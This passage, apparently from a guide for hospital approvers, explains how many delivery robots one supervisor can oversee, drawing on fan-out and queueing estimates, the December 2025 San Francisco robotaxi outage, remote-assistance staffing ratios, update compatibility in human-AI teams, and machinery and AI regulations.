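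Each robot in a mixed team needs a separate check that its neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. Suppose a supervisor has three delivery robots and adds a cleaning robot that can be left alone for only 5 minutes. The delivery robots need a total of 6 minutes of help, so the team isn't feasible because the cleaning robot will sometimes wait too long.

### Why fan-out is optimistic

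Crandall and colleagues describe fan-out as an upper bound. In the example, each robot needs 2 minutes of help in every 10, so five robots need all of the supervisor's time. One supervisor can handle all five only if their requests never overlap.

Real requests overlap, so the table uses a standard queueing calculation for the same robots. The averages are 8 and 2 minutes, but the calculation assumes that requests come at random and that some take longer than others.

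| Robots | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 20% | 0.4 minutes |
| 3 | 55% | 38% | 0.9 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 55% | 1.6 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 69% | 2.5 minutes |

With five robots, more than two thirds of requests arrive while the supervisor is helping another robot. The supervisor still has some free time, because a robot that is waiting doesn't make new requests. Someone who looked only at the supervisor's free time might therefore conclude there was room for a sixth robot.

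Crandall and Cummings, in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested several such estimates on people. Twelve participants directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. To pick up each object, the participant had to find a city on a map, which stood in for a visual task a real robot might need help with. After eight minutes the maze blew up and destroyed any robot still inside.

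People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but not many more beyond that. They lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with teams of two or four. The best team size was between four and six, depending on how much a lost robot mattered compared with a collected object. People also became worse at choosing which robot to help next as the team grew.

None of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings tried predicted this range consistently. The simple fan-out formula gave higher answers when the measurements came from larger teams, because neglect time changed. People supervising two robots had time to correct their paths whenever the robots seemed to behave oddly, while people supervising eight left them alone until they arrived. A hospital that measures neglect time with one robot and an attentive supervisor may therefore underestimate it.

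Another version of the formula adds the time that robots spend waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The formula gave fairly consistent answers, but they were too low. Crandall and Cummings did not intend their numbers to apply to real robots, and a maze game with students is weak evidence about robots in a hospital. The formula's answers can be too high or too low, so an approver should use them to choose a starting point for a trial.

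Five delivery robots with four modes each can be in 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of modes. If "park" is counted as the three modes it really is, each robot has six modes and the total is 7,776. The supervisor usually doesn't need to know all the combinations, because robots that don't affect each other can be considered one at a time. The combinations matter when robots do affect each other, for example when one parks in the corridor that another has chosen for its detour. Nobody can test a supervisor on 1,024 cases, so the approver should select those in which the robots get in each other's way.

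### When every robot needs help at once

The queueing table assumes that robots run into trouble independently, but a broken lift or a failed wireless network would stop them all at once. If five robots then need 2 minutes of help each, the last one waits 8 minutes before the supervisor starts on it. If the supervisor also needs a minute to work out which mode each robot is in, that wait grows to 12 minutes.

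This happened on a large scale in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog, and some cars held up traffic while they waited for an answer.

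The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a less favourable account in its report of a later public hearing. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right for the individual cars, since asking for confirmation is a sensible rule for one car at one dark signal. Waymo introduced the rule as a precaution early in its service, found that it worked in smaller outages, and has been revising it to suit a larger fleet.

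A robot that asks before changing mode is easier to predict, but thousands of robots may ask the same question at once. In the hospital, many robots could request permission to reroute at the same time if a burst pipe closes the main corridor. One remedy is to let the supervisor give one answer for all the affected robots.

Stalled cars also got in each other's way. A commentary published by Stanford CIS points out that someone may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the remote workers' system treats every car as independent. The fan-out formula also assumes independence.

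### How many vehicles companies assign to each person

Most of the recent staffing figures are for robotaxis, and few come with enough detail to check. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per person, although some of those vehicles would have been parked or charging. The Swedish trade magazine behind *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports these figures for two Chinese companies:

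| Company | Vehicles per remote worker |
|---|---|
| WeRide, 2024 | 10 |
| WeRide, 2025 | 40 |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 |
| Pony.ai | 20 |

The numbers in Elektroniktidningen are second-hand, taken from a newsletter that had followed the companies' calls with investors. The gap between 40 and 3 within one company suggests that a ratio depends on the site and the stage of deployment, and that a hospital shouldn't copy one from another site.

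These people also do a different job from the hospital's supervisor. Waymo says its remote workers don't monitor vehicles continuously but respond when a car requests help, and the car can reject their advice. A person can serve many more vehicles this way than by watching for trouble, but only if the vehicles detect when they need help. A robot taking a drawer of blood samples the wrong way won't request help if it hasn't detected the error.

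With a ratio of 43 and answers that take 30 seconds, the fan-out formula implies that each car has to manage without help for at least 42 × 0.5 = 21 minutes on average. Nobody outside the companies can compare this with the true figure. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the US senator asked declined to say how often their remote workers stepped in. A hospital buying robots, by contrast, can require the maker's records of help requests as a condition of the sale.

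The number of people on duty doesn't show whether their answers are right. Markey's office describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

Some of the companies' replies to the senator describe ways of coping with too few people. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox reports that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of robotaxis available when those staff are too busy. A hospital could do both by giving every robot a safe place to wait and keeping some robots in their bays when the supervisor has a queue.

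The approver can then base the number of robots on the longest wait the hospital will accept. Suppose a robot carrying medicines may stand still for no more than 5 minutes before someone attends to it, even if a lift failure stops all the robots at once. If each robot needs 2 minutes of help, the last of N robots waits 2(N − 1) minutes, so N can be at most 3. The hospital could start with three robots and stage a lift failure as a drill. If supervisors need only 1 minute per robot in the drill, the same limit allows six.

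### When a better update makes the team worse

A supervisor's knowledge can suddenly go out of date. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its whole fleet information about outages so that the cars would cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This was probably an improvement, but anyone who had learned to expect a pause there would now be wrong.

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of how such changes affect people who work with an AI, using the kind of assembly-line game described earlier. Workers first learned where one version of the AI went wrong, and the researchers then replaced it with a more accurate version. If the new version made mistakes in different cases, workers kept trusting it where it was now wrong, and the team could do worse than before even though the AI had improved.

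An invented example shows how large the loss can be, using the earlier game's payments (4 cents gained for accepting a correct judgement, 16 cents lost for accepting a wrong one). The old AI is wrong on all small circles, which make up 20 percent of the objects, and right on everything else. One possible update gets the small circles right but fails on red squares, which make up 10 percent of the objects. Another fails only on half of the small circles.

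| Version | AI's accuracy | Average earnings with the old beliefs | Average earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 80% | 3.2 cents | – |
| New AI, wrong on red squares | 90% | 1.2 cents | 3.6 cents |
| New AI, wrong on half of the small circles | 90% | 3.2 cents | 3.6 cents |

The two updates are equally accurate, but an experienced worker loses almost two thirds of their earnings under the first until they learn the new pattern, and loses nothing under the second. A newcomer with no old beliefs would not suffer this loss, so testing an update only on new recruits would miss it.

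Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it keeps working where users have learned to rely on the system. One way to measure this is

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

The update that fails on red squares scores 70/80, or 0.875, and the other scores 1. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed adding a penalty for mistakes on cases that the old version got right. Designers can adjust the penalty, and sometimes have to give up some accuracy for compatibility.

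*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve this trade-off by fitting the update to each user, because different people rely on a system in different cases. The results were uneven. In one dataset, the same method improved the trade-off by 72 percent for one user and worsened it by 21 percent for another. Personalized updates would also be a strange choice for a shared robot, because supervisors on successive shifts would need it to behave differently.

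Old beliefs could last longer among robot supervisors, who may get less feedback than the workers in the game.

### What to test again

The approver can begin by replaying recorded situations through the old and new software in simulation. Any difference in the robot's next action, destination or timing goes on a list. The list should include improvements, because a supervisor who expects the old behaviour may interrupt the new one. These are some changes to the delivery robot and the tests they would call for:

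| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The robot waits 40 seconds behind a bed instead of 20 | Predictions about blocked corridors, and how long requests now wait |
| A new mode for using lifts | The whole search for disagreements, and predictions for every transition into and out of the mode |
| A retrained network for steering | Recorded scenes in which its action changed, especially nearly identical pairs |
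| A new screen layout, with the same rules | Interaction time, and predictions made from the new screen |
| Faster map loading, with no change in behaviour | A replay to confirm that nothing else changed |

The prediction test described earlier can supply the questions. Both experienced and new supervisors should take it. It should include a few unchanged branches, because people who hear about an update may start to doubt rules that still hold.

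Retraining people on a fixed timetable doesn't replace this. Waymo wrote in its letter to the senator that it recertifies its remote workers every six months. It also checks in every software release that a car will refuse an unsafe suggestion. Both are worthwhile, but if a release changed the cars' behaviour a week after recertification, workers would have outdated beliefs about the cars for nearly half a year. Zoox gives its remote workers additional training when their tools change or its robotaxis start serving a new area, which is closer to what a hospital needs.

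If a maker updates two of a hospital's five robots first, a fault in the update will affect fewer of them. But for a few days the supervisor will have robots that look the same and follow different rules, so the software version works like a hidden mode. The screen should show each robot's version, or the hospital should assign the updated robots to a different supervisor.

The approver should also repeat the fan-out estimate. If the robot now asks for help half as often, neglect time rises and one person may be able to supervise more robots. But if the remaining requests are the difficult ones, interaction time also rises and cancels part of the gain.

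### What existing requirements ask for

Mavridou and colleagues collected 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 sources, including NASA, FAA and ISO standards. They sorted these into six categories with 21 subcategories. To check the scheme, they collected another 448 requirements from 19 other sources and could place 412 of them in an existing subcategory.

Several of their examples would suit the delivery robot:

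- The robot notifies its operator of mode changes in any safety-critical operation.
- It shows its current state and its projected future state, including how uncertain the projection is.
- It indicates whether the person or the system is expected to do a particular task at a particular time.
- It warns of a coming failure early enough for the person to adjust to the extra work.
- After a fault, it restarts only when someone deliberately restarts it.

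The second example, from NASA, is battery power compared with the distance still to travel. A screen that met this requirement would have warned the hospital's supervisor that the blood samples might not reach the laboratory.

Requirements about mode changes are rare, making up ten of the 361 in the first collection and six of the 448 in the second. The second collection also has only one requirement about recovering from failures, three about starting or restarting a system, and four about overriding it or shutting it down. Mavridou and colleagues regard this as a real gap, since control passes between robot and person at these moments. The counts measure how often people have written such requirements, not how much they matter, and a single well-written rule could cover every mode change. But a hospital that copies its specification from existing documents could easily end up with pages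 about displays and nothing about what "resume" does after a fault.

### Which laws and standards apply

Of the main rules, US aircraft certification rule 25.1302 comes closest to directly requiring predictability. It took effect in 2013 and covers the equipment that crews of large aircraft use. Any equipment behaviour that matters in operation must be predictable and unambiguous, and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. The manufacturer must show that trained crews can do their work safely with the equipment. The Boeing 777 and Airbus A320 were designed long before this rule, so their record doesn't show how well it works. The rule doesn't apply to hospital robots, but its wording is a good model for a purchase contract.

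The EU Machinery Regulation matters more to the hospital, because a delivery robot is a machine. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive. A machine whose operating modes need different protective measures or working procedures must have a selector that can be locked in each position, and each position must correspond to a single mode. Because this requirement covers modes that a person selects, it would not by itself stop a designer from giving the same label to three kinds of "park" that the robot enters on its own.

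The regulation has separate requirements for mobile machines that work autonomously. A remote supervisor must receive enough information to see completely and accurately how the machine is operating and moving, and must be alerted to dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor may use remote commands only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The approver would need legal advice on whether these limits allow a button such as "go and charge". The regulation also requires machines designed to change their own behaviour and work with varying autonomy to communicate what they are going to do, and why, in a way operators can understand.

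ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is a safety standard for industrial robots, such as the arms in a car factory. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, and a hospital delivery robot is outside its main purpose. The 2011 edition required a clear indication of the selected mode and did not allow selecting a mode to start the robot moving. Both rules are sensible for any robot.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance that helps with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The system must show the driver its status, monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn them if not. It is a useful example of a rule that makes the supervisor's attention part of the system's design. It is written for one driver in one car, so it gives no guidance on dividing attention among five robots.

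Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override it and stop it. A delivery robot might count as a high-risk AI system if it uses a trained network to avoid people, but might not if it follows written rules.

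The date when Article 14 starts to apply is less settled than the others. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The approver should therefore check the current official text for the date, as well as for the exact wording of every rule.

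None of these five appears to set a maximum number of modes or branches. Such a limit would be easy to check, but a maker could meet it by merging three modes under one name, which is how "park" became confusing. The hospital can set limits on results instead. It might approve three robots per supervisor, on condition that no more than 5 percent of supervisors wrongly predict what "resume" will do after a low battery and that no robot waits more than 5 minutes in a staged lift failure. Within those limits, the maker could choose how many modes the robot has.
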